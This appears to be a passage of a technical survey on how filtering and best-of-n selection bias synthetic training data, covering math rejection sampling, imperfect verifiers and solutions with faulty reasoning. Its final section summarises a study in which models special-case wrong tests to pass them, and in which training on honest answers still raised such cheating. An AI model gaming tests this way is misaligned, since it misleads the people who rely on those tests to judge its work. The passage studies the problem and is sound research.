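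A filter can change the variety of the training data as well as its difficulty. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) trains a model on chains of solutions to the same task, in which later solutions are supposed to differ from earlier ones. The first solution in a chain of twenty passed its tests 78.7 per cent of the time and the twentieth 61.6 per cent, though the rate fluctuated considerably in between. A correctness filter would thus keep about 78 twentieth solutions for every 100 first ones, and the data would lose some of the variety that the chains were meant to provide. The paper compared training with and without such a filter, and both versions substantially widened the range of new problems that the model could solve. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of incorrect solutions, because it didn't hold the training budget fixed.

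### The best answer per prompt and the best answers overall

Developers can also change the mix of prompts without a separate filter by choosing the highest-scoring answers in the whole dataset instead of the highest-scoring answer for each prompt. In the table of scores from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this method replaced the answer to prompt 5 with a second answer to prompt 3.

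Choosing the best answers overall is a way of filtering by score. Since the sixth-highest score is 0.6, keeping the top five is the same as keeping every answer that scores at least 0.7. This keeps two of the four answers to prompt 3, one each for prompts 1, 2 and 4, and none for prompt 5. Like the procedure that keeps every passing answer, it weights each prompt by its pass rate, which here depends on how generously the reward model scores answers to that prompt.

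Choosing the five best answers overall, instead of the best answer to each prompt, raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.78, but the chosen answers are no better relative to others for the same prompt. The winners chosen per prompt score 0.250 above their prompts' averages, and the five best overall score 0.245 above theirs. The gain comes entirely from replacing the answer to prompt 5, where the average score is 0.45, with a second answer to prompt 3, where it is 0.575.

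The effect is much larger if prompts differ more. Suppose scores are normally distributed around each prompt's average with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The developer samples four answers per prompt and keeps the top quarter overall, which gives the same number of examples as keeping one per prompt. A prompt whose average is one standard deviation above the mean contributes 2.1 examples on average. One whose average is one standard deviation below the mean contributes 0.1 on average, and nine out of ten such prompts contribute none.

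The kept answers then score 1.80 above the overall mean, compared with 1.03 for the best of four answers to each prompt. But half of the 1.80 comes from favoring prompts with high averages. The kept answers score only 0.90 above the average for their own prompts, so by this measure they are worse than the best of four.

A prompt's average score may be a poor measure of the quality of its answers. Reward models can overrate every answer on one topic. As Smith and Winkler's point about shared errors implies, such an error does not change which answer to a prompt scores highest. It does affect a choice across prompts. If the reward model added 0.3 to the score of every answer to prompt 5 in the table, the same answer would be chosen for each prompt, but two answers to prompt 5 would enter the overall top five and prompt 1 would drop out.

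Choosing overall makes sense when scores are comparable across prompts and some prompts have no answer worth learning from. If every answer to a prompt is bad, keeping the least bad one teaches the model a bad answer. A developer can avoid this by first filtering out answers below a minimum score, then keeping the best remaining answer for each prompt. With a minimum of 0.7, the table would yield one answer each for prompts 1 to 4, so prompt 5 would still be missing but prompt 3 would no longer count twice.

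### A filter that makes mistakes

The examples so far assumed a filter that catches every bad answer. Suppose instead that it misses a random 5 per cent of them and never rejects a good answer. With a = 0.72, the missed bad answers make up 1.4 per cent of everything the model writes and 1.9 per cent of the answers that pass the filter. If the score is unrelated to whether an answer is good, they also make up 1.9 per cent of the training data, whether filtering comes before or after choosing the best.

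If failures always score higher, selection makes missed failures much more common. These are the expected results for 10,000 prompts with ten answers each.

| Order | Good answers kept | Missed failures kept | Missed failures' share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter then choose | 8,685 | 1,315 | 13% |
| Choose then filter | 374 | 481 | 56% |

When the developer filters first, the chosen answer is a failure if the filter misses even one failure among the ten answers, because a missed failure outscores every remaining good answer. The probability of this is 1 − 0.986^10, or 13 per cent. When the developer chooses first, the top answer is a failure for 96 per cent of prompts. The filter catches 95 per cent of these failures, but the ones it misses still outnumber the prompts where all ten answers were good.

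Choosing first keeps fewer missed failures in total, 481 compared with 1,315, because it keeps far fewer examples overall. The share of missed failures matters more for training than the total, since a developer who needs a certain number of examples would keep processing prompts until they had enough. In 10,000 examples collected by choosing first, about 5,600 would be missed failures.

A smaller n reduces the problem under both orders. With n = 4, the shares are 5.5 per cent when the developer filters first and 12 per cent when the developer chooses first. With n = 100, they are 76 per cent and almost 100 per cent. When n is large, the samples are more likely to include an answer that the score overrates and the filter misses.

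Filters probably don't miss failures at random, because a wrong answer that looks convincing may fool both the reward model and the filter. In the worst case, the missed failures score higher than all other failures. A developer who chooses the best answer before filtering then keeps a missed failure whenever the batch contains one, and their share of the data rises from 56 to 78 per cent. The share stays at 13 per cent when the developer filters first, because missed failures already scored higher than every good answer.

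Hard prompts are especially vulnerable to missed failures, even when the score does not favour those failures. If a filter misses a share ε of failures on a prompt with a true pass rate of a, the chance that a passing answer is really a failure is (1−a)·ε/(a + (1−a)·ε), according to *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). With ε at 5 per cent, this chance is 0.6 per cent for a true pass rate of 0.9, 31 per cent for 0.1, and 83 per cent for 0.01. The paper uses the formula to explain why answers that first pass after many attempts are less trustworthy, because a long run of failures suggests that the true pass rate is low.

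When the filter is imperfect, sampling until an answer passes therefore lets wrong answers into the training data. In the example with easy and hard prompts, hard prompts would still supply half of the data, but 31 per cent of their answers would be wrong. If the model never gets a prompt right, every answer from that prompt would be wrong.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) observed this effect in programs written by two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Code Llama 7B. The rate of false positives, programs that pass the available tests but contain bugs, rose with the number of attempts per problem. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, leaving problems where a false positive was more likely. The paper also assigned a penalty to each false positive and found that the best number of attempts was small even if generating programs cost nothing. With a high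 enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the problems at all.

That analysis concerns answers for immediate use, but developers making training data face a similar choice. Giving up on a prompt after a few failures biases the data towards easy prompts, while continuing adds more false positives. The right limit depends on how often the filter misses failures, which developers have to estimate by checking a sample of passing answers with a more reliable method. The sample should cover several levels of difficulty, since an overall rate would mostly reflect the easy prompts.

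The false-positive rate can also vary with the model that wrote the answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed an earlier finding that a model's accuracy on a single attempt is correlated with its false-positive rate, using three sets of programming problems. A developer who changes the model that generates the answers should therefore measure the filter's errors again.

Filters also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good answers. Cheng and colleagues measured both kinds of error by comparing part of their verifier with human judgements of 500 texts. At a lenient setting, 87.1 per cent of the texts it accepted were good, and it accepted 99.2 per cent of the good texts. At the strictest setting, 99.8 per cent of the texts it accepted were good, but it rejected 22 per cent of the good texts.

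The effect of these false rejections depends on the order. Suppose a filter rejects all bad answers and also 22 per cent of good ones, with a = 0.72, n = 10 and scores unrelated to the filter. Choosing first now keeps 56 per cent of prompts instead of 72. Filtering first loses only about one prompt in 4,000, because another answer usually passes, although the winner is now the best of five or six instead of seven. A developer who filters first can therefore use a stricter filter, at least for prompts with high pass rates. On hard prompts with a single good answer, falsely rejecting that answer removes the prompt under either order.

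Strict filtering can lower accuracy when rejected texts are retried with feedback. Cheng and colleagues' final dataset was 94.3 per cent accurate at the strictest setting, compared with 99.1 per cent at the setting they chose. They attribute the fall to false rejections, which led the language model to rewrite correct texts. Drawing a fresh answer instead of asking for a correction would avoid this problem.

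### What each order costs

The main argument for choosing first is that the filter runs once per prompt instead of n times. This matters when the filter is slow or expensive, such as a test that takes an hour or an expert's review. If the filter is quick, such as a comparison with a known answer, filtering first can take less work overall, because the developer has to score only the samples that pass. With a = 0.72 and n = 10, that means an average of 7.2 scores per prompt instead of 10.

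Comparing compute per prompt is misleading, though, because choosing first discards some prompts after generating and scoring all their answers. If the score is unrelated to the filter, choosing first requires 13.9 generated answers and 1.4 filter runs for each example in the finished data, while filtering first requires ten generated answers and ten filter runs. Choosing first then uses less compute if one filter run takes more than about 0.45 times the compute of generating an answer plus 0.78 times the compute of scoring one. If answers that fail the filter always score higher than those that pass, choosing first requires 267 generated answers and 27 filter runs per example, so it needs more generation, scoring and filtering than filtering first.

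A third procedure avoids most of this trade-off. The developer scores all n answers, then runs the filter on them from the highest score down until one passes. This keeps the same answer as filtering before choosing, but the filter rarely has to check every answer. The table gives the expected number of filter runs for 1,000 prompts with ten answers each and a pass rate of 0.72.

| Procedure | Filter runs if scores are unrelated to the filter | Filter runs if failures always score higher |
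|---|---|---|
| Filter every answer, then choose | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Choose, then filter the winner | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Move down the ranking until one passes | 1,389 | 3,800 |

In the first column of results, 389 extra filter runs recover the 28 per cent of prompts that choosing first would lose. In the second, the extra runs raise the share of prompts kept from 3.7 per cent to nearly all. A developer who needs to limit filter runs could stop after three answers per prompt and keep 98 per cent of prompts in the first case and 44 per cent in the second. An imperfect filter makes the same errors as in filter then choose, so the 13 per cent share of missed failures in the earlier example remains.

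*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* treats the number of filter runs as one part of a larger budget. Its method measures a given verifier's errors, then chooses which models to sample from, how many answers to generate, how many times to run the verifier and what threshold to apply. It also allows for correlation between repeated runs on the same answer. If the verifier makes the same mistake every time, rerunning it adds cost without catching more failures, and the money would be better spent on more answers or a different check.

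Another argument for choosing first is that a failing answer at the top of the ranking is a sign that the score is unreliable for that prompt, so the prompt may be better left out. This can be a good reason to drop a prompt, but a developer who moves down the ranking instead can also see which prompts had a failing answer at the top and inspect them before deciding. If most of them are hard prompts, removing them all would produce the skewed mix described above.

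If the losing answers are unavailable, the developer can only filter after choosing the best. This happens when someone downloads a dataset of winning answers and removes those that fail a new check, or when a team discovers a fault in its data after deleting the other candidates. Storing all n answers with their scores costs little compared with generating them, and it lets the developer replace a rejected winner with the next-best answer that passes.

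## Mathematics data: how a correctness filter favours easy problems

Many mathematics problems have a single known answer, so a program can check a model's solution by comparing final answers. Developers usually sample the same number of solutions to every problem and train on all the correct ones. They don't rank the solutions by score, so correctness is the only criterion for selection, and it favours problems that the model can already solve.

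### How equal sampling produces unequal data

If a developer makes K attempts at a problem with pass rate a, the expected number of correct solutions is K·a, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1−a)^K. The table assumes equal numbers of problems at each of four pass rates and 32 attempts per problem. The last three columns show each group's share of the data when the developer keeps every correct solution, keeps at most ten per problem, or keeps at most one per problem.

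| Pass rate | Expected correct solutions | Chance of at least one | Share of data, all kept | Share, at most ten kept | Share, one kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.8 | nearly 100% | 60% | 43% | 31% |
| 50% | 16 | nearly 100% | 33% | 42% | 31% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 97% | 7% | 14% | 30% |
| 1% | 0.32 | 28% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

Sampling more doesn't change the mix for a developer who keeps every correct solution, because the easiest group produces ninety times as many as the hardest for any K. Sampling more does help a developer who keeps only one solution per problem. With 320 attempts per problem, 96 per cent of the hardest problems would have a correct solution, and the four groups would have nearly equal shares of the data.

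Both cases follow Cheng and colleagues' rule that selection weights each item by its chance of success. Their general formula for that chance is 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p_K), where p_k is the chance that attempt k succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. The value of p_k can change between attempts, but if the attempts are independent, every p_k equals a.

Their proof also gives a measure of the distortion, the variance of the chance of success divided by the square of its mean. This equals the average squared relative change in an item's weight. In the example, it is 0.88 if the developer keeps every correct solution and 0.15 if the developer keeps only one. The measure depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty, not on how hard they are overall. A model that solved every problem 1 per cent of the time would produce little data, but filtering would not distort the mix of problems.

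### The missing problems in MATH

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, measured this bias using MATH, a collection of competition problems that people have sorted into five levels of difficulty. They examined the part of MetaMathQA, a synthetic dataset, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote new solutions to MATH's training problems. Level 5, the hardest, has the most problems in the original set, but it accounted for only 10.5 per cent of the samples in this part, and 51.1 per cent of its problems had no new solution.

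The dataset covers 82.8 per cent of MATH's training problems, so a developer who checked only overall coverage could easily miss how many hard problems were absent. Tong and colleagues also found that the bias was weaker in GSM8K, where a model can solve most problems in a few attempts.

Developers also filter the problems themselves, which can remove still more of the hard ones. *FLAMES* (2025) took a filter meant to discard unsolvable synthetic problems and tested it on 500 genuine, human-written problems from MATH. The filter rejected 14 per cent of level 1 problems and 49 per cent of level 5 problems. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) used a pair of model critics to reject doubtful samples and found that the rejected ones were consistently more complex. Some of the complex samples probably deserve rejection, since a model makes more mistakes on them, but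 the *FLAMES* result shows that a filter's false rejections can also rise with difficulty.

### Setting a quota of correct solutions

Tong and colleagues first checked whether a model could solve the missing problems at all. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open mathematical model with 7 billion parameters, reached the right final answer at least once on 90 per cent of a set of 500 MATH test problems when given more than 100 attempts at each.

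They then replaced the fixed number of attempts with a quota of correct solutions. One version samples each problem until it has 40 correct solutions. The other sets the quota in proportion to the share of attempts that fail, so the hardest problems get up to 192 and every problem gets at least one. Both versions limit the number of attempts per problem. Each version produced a dataset of about 590,000 examples from the training problems of MATH and GSM8K.

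The table compares coverage (the percentage of problems with at least one correct solution) for MetaMathQA, ordinary rejection sampling with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, and the two quotas. The last two columns give the average number of solutions per problem.

| MATH level | Coverage, MetaMathQA | Coverage, ordinary sampling | Coverage, either quota | Solutions, 40 each | Solutions, more for harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
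| 1 | 98.1 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 40.0 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 93.6 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 3 | 86.7 | 95.2 | 99.9 | 39.8 | 54.9 |
| 4 | 76.6 | 89.8 | 99.7 | 39.5 | 79.6 |
| 5 | 48.9 | 62.9 | 99.1 | 37.1 | 107.1 |

This coverage took about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. Tong and colleagues estimate that filling 90 per cent of the quotas instead of 95 would have taken about 5 million samples for the equal quota and over 15 million for the other. Most of the samples therefore went to the last few problems.

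To test the data, they fine-tuned four base models on each dataset and on 590,000 examples from ordinary rejection sampling with the same generator. The table gives percentage accuracy on the MATH test problems and the average across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | MATH, ordinary | MATH, 40 each | MATH, more for harder | Average, ordinary | Average, 40 each | Average, more for harder |
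|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 39.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two small general models gained five to seven points on MATH. The quota that favors hard problems did better on average than the equal quota, but compared with ordinary sampling, it lowered GSM8K accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 points for all four base models. This tradeoff is unavoidable with a fixed number of examples, because extra solutions to hard problems replace solutions to easy ones.

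The two stronger models gained only about one point on average. For DeepSeekMath-7B, nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, TheoremQA, while accuracy on college mathematics fell. Tong and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned most of what they could from the training problems. Another possible reason is that they were already nearly as accurate as DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, the model that wrote the solutions. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL scores 53.1 on MATH and averages 49.3, while DeepSeekMath-7B trained on ordinary data had already reached 53.0 and 48.3.

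Tong and colleagues also added one correct solution for each problem that ordinary sampling had missed. This hardly improved accuracy on MATH, so the gain didn't come from coverage alone. One solution was enough for easy problems, however. When the dataset was small and the quota for hard problems left some easy ones without any solutions, guaranteeing each easy problem one solution raised GSM8K accuracy by about eight points.

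The comparison holds the number of training examples fixed but not the amount of sampling. A developer with limited computing power might prefer a method that needs less sampling, such as making extra attempts only on problems that remain unsolved. Tong and colleagues recreated an earlier method of this kind, ToRA, which also limits how many solutions it keeps. Level 1 problems ended up with 5.0 solutions on average and level 5 problems with 3.8, a much smaller imbalance than in ordinary sampling. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises the number of attempts in stages, for example from 2 to 10 to 100. If only unsolved problems go on to the next stage, a problem with a 1 per cent pass rate has a 68 per cent chance of ending up with a solution, while an easy problem rarely needs more than two attempts. In that paper, fine-tuning directly on the resulting data brought only marginal gains,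 and merging the data with another dataset worked better.

### Wrong solutions that fill the quota

If a filter accepts 5 per cent of wrong solutions, about 83 per cent of the accepted solutions to a problem with a 1 per cent success rate are wrong, as calculated earlier. That percentage is the same after 32 attempts as after a thousand, but setting a quota of accepted solutions for each problem adds more solutions to such hard problems to the training data.

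At these rates, 32 attempts produce about 1.9 accepted solutions, of which 1.6 are wrong. Filling a quota of 40 takes about 670 attempts, and 33 of the 40 solutions are wrong. Even a problem the model can never solve would fill its quota after about 800 attempts, so a full quota doesn't show that the model can solve the problem.

Suppose the same filter checks solutions to the four groups of problems in the first table. If the developer keeps every accepted solution, 8 per cent of the data is wrong. An equal quota for every problem raises this to 30 per cent, and a quota proportional to the measured failure rate raises it to 45 per cent. Keeping every accepted solution favours easy problems, but it also reduces the share of data from problems where the filter is least reliable.

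The false-acceptance rate depends heavily on the form of the answer. A rate of 5 per cent would be high for problems whose answer could be any number, but on a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25 per cent of the time. If the model can solve such a question in 10 per cent of attempts and guesses otherwise, 69 per cent of its accepted solutions are guesses. Developers can reduce false acceptance by rewriting multiple-choice questions so that the model has to produce the answer itself.

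### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A filter that compares final answers can also accept a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Tong and colleagues note this possibility and set it aside. Their benchmarks have the same weakness, because a model that had learned to reason this way would also score well on them.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, measured the problem through a manual review of solutions. Few of the correct answers on MATH came from faulty reasoning, but the share rose with difficulty. The paper estimated that faulty reasoning produced 30 per cent of the correct answers to problems that the model had answered correctly only once in 256 attempts.

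That estimate suggests that unsound solutions reached the right answer in roughly one attempt in 850. At that rate, about a tenth of the accepted solutions to a problem with a 1 per cent success rate would be unsound, compared with the 83 per cent above. For a problem with a 0.1 per cent success rate, more than half would be unsound. A quota of 40 may therefore be safe for moderately difficult problems but still fill up with unsound solutions on the hardest ones.

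Later models may more often reach right answers by faulty reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. They sorted 131 faults in solutions with right answers into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was valid, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as "simplifying" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In 21 cases, which they call miracle steps, the right result appeared with no derivation.

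Some of these faults matter more than others. A solution that justifies a general formula by testing three cases has a gap, but it may still teach something useful about the problem. A miracle step teaches the model to state an answer it hasn't derived.

Mang and colleagues then asked the model for final answers without any reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for between 33 and 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems where it had produced miracle steps, the figure was 83 per cent. Random guessing can't explain these results. Answers in the AIME competition, one of the benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4 per cent of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model memorized some answers during its original training. If so, the false-acceptance rate is highest on well-known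 problems, which developers also use most often for training.

They also found 32 questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always by faulty reasoning. A developer who filtered those attempts by final answer would have counted all 32 questions as covered while keeping only unsound solutions. Stronger models from 2025 also used faulty reasoning on these questions, in 4 of 29 correct answers for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates aren't typical, since Mang and colleagues chose questions that were hard to answer with sound reasoning.

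The choice of generator matters too. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that, on AIME problems, general-purpose models reached right answers through faulty reasoning much more often than specialized mathematical models did, because they were more likely to skip steps or make unjustified assumptions.

The most direct remedy is to check the reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained a reward model to grade each solution against criteria written for that problem, then used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting model produced at least one solution with both the right answer and sound reasoning, in 1,024 attempts, on 62.6 per cent of AIME problems, compared with 26.7 per cent when the rewards were for final answers. Miracle steps also became 71 per cent less common. A developer could use the same kind of grader as a second filter in rejection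 sampling, although the experiment didn't test this, and each new problem would need its own criteria.

Requiring several correct answers before accepting a problem doesn't change the expected proportion of unsound solutions among those that pass for that problem. The rule would mainly remove problems with low pass rates, which restores the bias that the quota was meant to remove. Sending unsolved problems to a stronger model reduces both this bias and the proportion of unsound solutions. If the true success rate on a problem rises from 1 to 30 per cent while the filter still accepts 5 per cent of wrong solutions, the wrong share of accepted solutions falls from 83 to about 10 per cent, and the problem needs far fewer attempts. Cheng and colleagues similarly had a small model try every synthetic record first and passed only its failures on unusual cases to a large one, which cut the use of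 the large model by a factor of about eleven.

### Capping the easy problems

A developer can instead limit how many solutions each problem contributes. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond Human Data* with ReST-EM, a Google DeepMind method that samples solutions, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes the base model on them and repeats the cycle. They sampled 32 solutions to each MATH problem and capped the number they kept so that easy problems would not dominate. Their models improved more when fine-tuned on these solutions than on human-written ones.

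A cap takes little extra work and doesn't raise the proportion of wrong solutions to any given problem, but it can't add solutions to hard problems. In the first table, a cap of ten gives problems with pass rates of 90 and 50 per cent the same share of the data. The hardest group's share only doubles, from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent, and 72 per cent of its problems are still missing. Weighting each solution by the inverse of its problem's pass rate has a similar limit. If a problem has one correct solution in 32 attempts, that solution counts as much as 32 solutions to an easy problem, but the data still contains only one way of solving it.

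### Giving the model the answer

When the model fails to solve a problem, *STaR* (2022) tells it the right answer and asks it to explain how to reach that answer. The method fine-tunes on these explanations together with the solutions the model found unaided. This adds the missing problems to the training data with very little sampling, and knowing the answer can help the model work backwards or notice a mistake.

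Showing the model the answer also makes the filter almost useless, because the model can repeat that answer at the end of any argument. If a model always gave the right answer but found a sound derivation only 1 per cent of the time, 99 per cent of the accepted solutions would be unsound. Singh and colleagues tried the method in preliminary experiments and found that it substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning. *STaR* reports that, even without a hint, questions a model can often get right by chance, such as those with two possible answers, produce many poor explanations.

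### Keeping problems with mixed outcomes

Many developers train only on problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The practice is common in reinforcement learning, where some algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same problem and so learn nothing when every attempt has the same outcome. It also avoids using computation on problems the model has already mastered.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) applied this rule to 100 arithmetic problems, of which 33 were easy, 33 medium and 34 hard for the model being trained. The study sampled eight attempts at each problem and kept only the problems with between one and seven correct answers, which left 26 easy, 33 medium and 14 hard. It defined a hard problem as one with at most one correct answer in eight, so each of the 14 remaining hard problems had exactly one and would have been removed if that attempt had failed.

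If a problem has pass rate a and is attempted K times, the rule keeps it with probability 1 − a^K − (1−a)^K. With eight attempts, this is 99 per cent at a pass rate of 50 per cent, 57 per cent at a pass rate of 10 or 90 per cent, and 8 per cent at a pass rate of 1 per cent. The rule removes very easy and very hard problems equally, so it reduces the excess of easy problems without recovering the hard ones. Stricter versions remove more of both. *SwS* (2025), which writes new problems aimed at a model's weaknesses, keeps those with pass rates between 25 and 75 per cent, which are about 35 per cent of the problems it generates.

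Developers can return to the excluded problems later. *EmbodiedMind* leaves the hardest prompts out of its first stage of fine-tuning, then brings them back during reinforcement learning, where the model retries them until it succeeds or reaches a limit. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) instead uses each hard problem to create easier ones that need the same reasoning, and keeps those that the model being trained sometimes solves. This method produced a suitable new problem for 28 hard problems, compared with 13 when a strong model wrote new problems directly. The easier problems may teach the missing skills, but the hard problems themselves remain outside the data.

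### Training on failed attempts

Rejection sampling normally discards all failed attempts, which are most common on hard problems. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrajFusion, a method that uses some of these failures. It joins several wrong solutions and one correct solution into a single training example, with a short remark after each wrong solution to mark the mistake. The number of wrong solutions grows with the failure rate and with how many different wrong answers the model gave. Hard problems therefore produce longer examples, and a problem the model always solves contributes only a correct solution.

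Deng and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem and compared TrajFusion with ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems and correct solutions. With 15,000 examples, TrajFusion raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on MATH from 29.5 to 36.6 per cent, and DeepSeekMath-7B's from 51.8 to 55.8. With 100,000 examples, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 51.4 per cent for Llama3-8B and from 56.2 to 59.1 for DeepSeekMath-7B. Varied mistakes were more useful than repeated ones. When examples contained about one wrong solution on average, choosing solutions with different wrong answers gave 43.2 per cent on MATH, compared with 40.7 for choosing those with the most common wrong answer.

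Because both methods used the same problems, the gain can't come from better coverage of problems. Some of it may come from the extra text, since the combined examples are longer and the model trains on every part of them, including the mistakes. Results on AIME are less certain. In one comparison, accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent when the model answered each problem once, but the average over 16 attempts stayed at 15.6 per cent.

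Each TrajFusion example must still end with a correct solution, so Deng and colleagues dropped every problem that had none. On DeepMath, one of their datasets, their generator almost always solved about 40 per cent of the problems and almost always failed on about 18 per cent. The method makes more use of hard problems that the model occasionally solves, but the training data still leaves out those it never solves.

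## Code data with every cheating answer removed

A filter that checks only final answers can let faulty reasoning into mathematics data. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, an August 2025 post by Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner, describes a similar problem with code. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The three removed every cheating answer from a set of programming answers and fine-tuned a model on the rest. Under one form of training, the model cheated more often than before.

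### The experiment

In each task, the model had to write a short program and saw some test cases, one of which was wrong. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test listed 20 as the correct answer for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. An otherwise correct program can pass such a test only by special-casing, which means returning the expected output for that input instead of computing it. Azarbal and colleagues counted special-casing as cheating.

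The researchers sampled answers from GPT-4o-mini with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. A judge model classified 28 per cent of the answers as cheats. The researchers drew ten answers to each task, kept one at random from those that didn't cheat, and dropped the task if all ten did. They scored answers only on honesty, so filtering before or after choosing would have given the same data. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

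They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways. Standard training kept the system prompt that encouraged cheating in front of every task. The other method, which they called re-contextualization, removed the prompt, so the model learned to give the same answers without it. They tested both models on new tasks of the same kind, with and without the prompt.

Standard training lowered the cheating rate. Re-contextualized training raised it significantly above the original model's rate, even though every training answer was honest.

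The researchers also trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. With the encouraging prompt removed, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated at high rates. In all four models, re-contextualized training led to more cheating than standard training.

For comparison, the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on answers that all cheated. Training on honest answers without the encouraging prompt led to nearly as much cheating as training on cheating answers with it. A commenter objected that this comparison changes the prompt as well as the answers. A model trained to cheat when told to may mostly learn to follow instructions, which wouldn't necessarily make it cheat unprompted. When the researchers removed the prompt in both cases, training on cheating answers led to more cheating than training on honest ones. The filter therefore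 reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

Another commenter suspected that some cheats had escaped the filter. This was reasonable, since the two or three found by hand were about 2 per cent of the answers the judge had accepted. But any that remained would have been in both training sets, and standard training reduced cheating. They could still have increased cheating more without the encouraging prompt, since the model would then have learned to cheat without being told to. Azarbal and colleagues had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model picked either an honest program or a special-cased one.

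### The reasoning that came with the honest answers

Each training answer contained reasoning followed by a program, and the filter checked only the program for cheating. According to a judge model, 50 per cent of the reasoning traces in the final dataset mentioned a test case, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent pointed out that a test was wrong. In one trace, the model considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, then decided to write the correct logic first. Most traces were less suspicious. The authors drew ten at random and judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

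Fine-tuning raises the probability of all the text in an answer, including the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues argue that their training taught the model to think about passing the tests more often than it would have without the encouraging prompt. On a new task, the same reasoning might lead it to cheat.

A calculation shows how the same dataset of honest answers could raise cheating in some models and lower it in others. Suppose the model cheats in 50 per cent of answers that state an intention to pass the tests and in 9 per cent of the rest. If 46 per cent of its answers under the encouraging prompt state this intention, it cheats 28 per cent of the time, and 32 per cent of its honest answers state the intention, as in the experiment. Suppose also that training brings the share of answers stating the intention to 32 per cent and changes nothing else. The first row of the table describes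 standard training, and the other two describe training without the encouraging prompt, for models with different habits.

| Starting point | Answers stating the intention, before and after training | Cheating rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging prompt | 46%, then 32% | 28%, then 22% |
| No encouragement, model seldom thinks about passing tests | 10%, then 32% | 13%, then 22% |
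| No encouragement, model often thinks about passing tests | 80%, then 32% | 42%, then 22% |

These assumptions reproduce the direction of the results for GPT-4o-mini under both kinds of training, and the fall in GPT-4.1. They leave out the effect of training on honest programs, which should make the model less likely to cheat after any line of thought. If training also cut both probabilities of cheating by a third, the rate in the second row would still rise, but only from 13 to 15 per cent. Longer training might reverse the increase, as one commenter expected. Another suggested that the reasoning matters so much because training changes a model's style of reasoning more easily than its choice of final answer, which then tends to follow from the reasoning.

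The most direct way to check whether the reasoning explains the increase would be to train on the programs alone. Several commenters asked for this, and one predicted that most of the increase would vanish. The authors agreed that the experiment would be very informative. They also considered choosing, from the ten answers to each task, one whose reasoning didn't mention the tests. They predicted that if this halved the mentions of tests, the effect would shrink by 40 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and by 70 per cent for the other models. These are forecasts, so the explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

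### Whether the filter removed the tempting tasks

Filtering also changes which tasks remain, and one commenter thought this explained much of the effect. On tasks where the model is inclined to cheat, the honest answers are those in which it resisted, so they should teach restraint. On tasks with little opportunity to cheat, an answer that talks about the tests and then solves the problem honestly may be as close to cheating as the model gets. If filtering removes most tasks of the first kind, training will on balance reinforce thinking about cheating.

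The commenter proposed keeping exactly one honest answer per task, and estimated an 80 per cent chance that this would at least halve the effect in models other than GPT-4o-mini. The authors replied that they had already built the dataset this way. The table shows how much protection ten samples provide.

| Cheating rate on the task | Expected honest answers out of ten | Chance that the task drops out |
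|---|---|---|
| 28% | 7.2 | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

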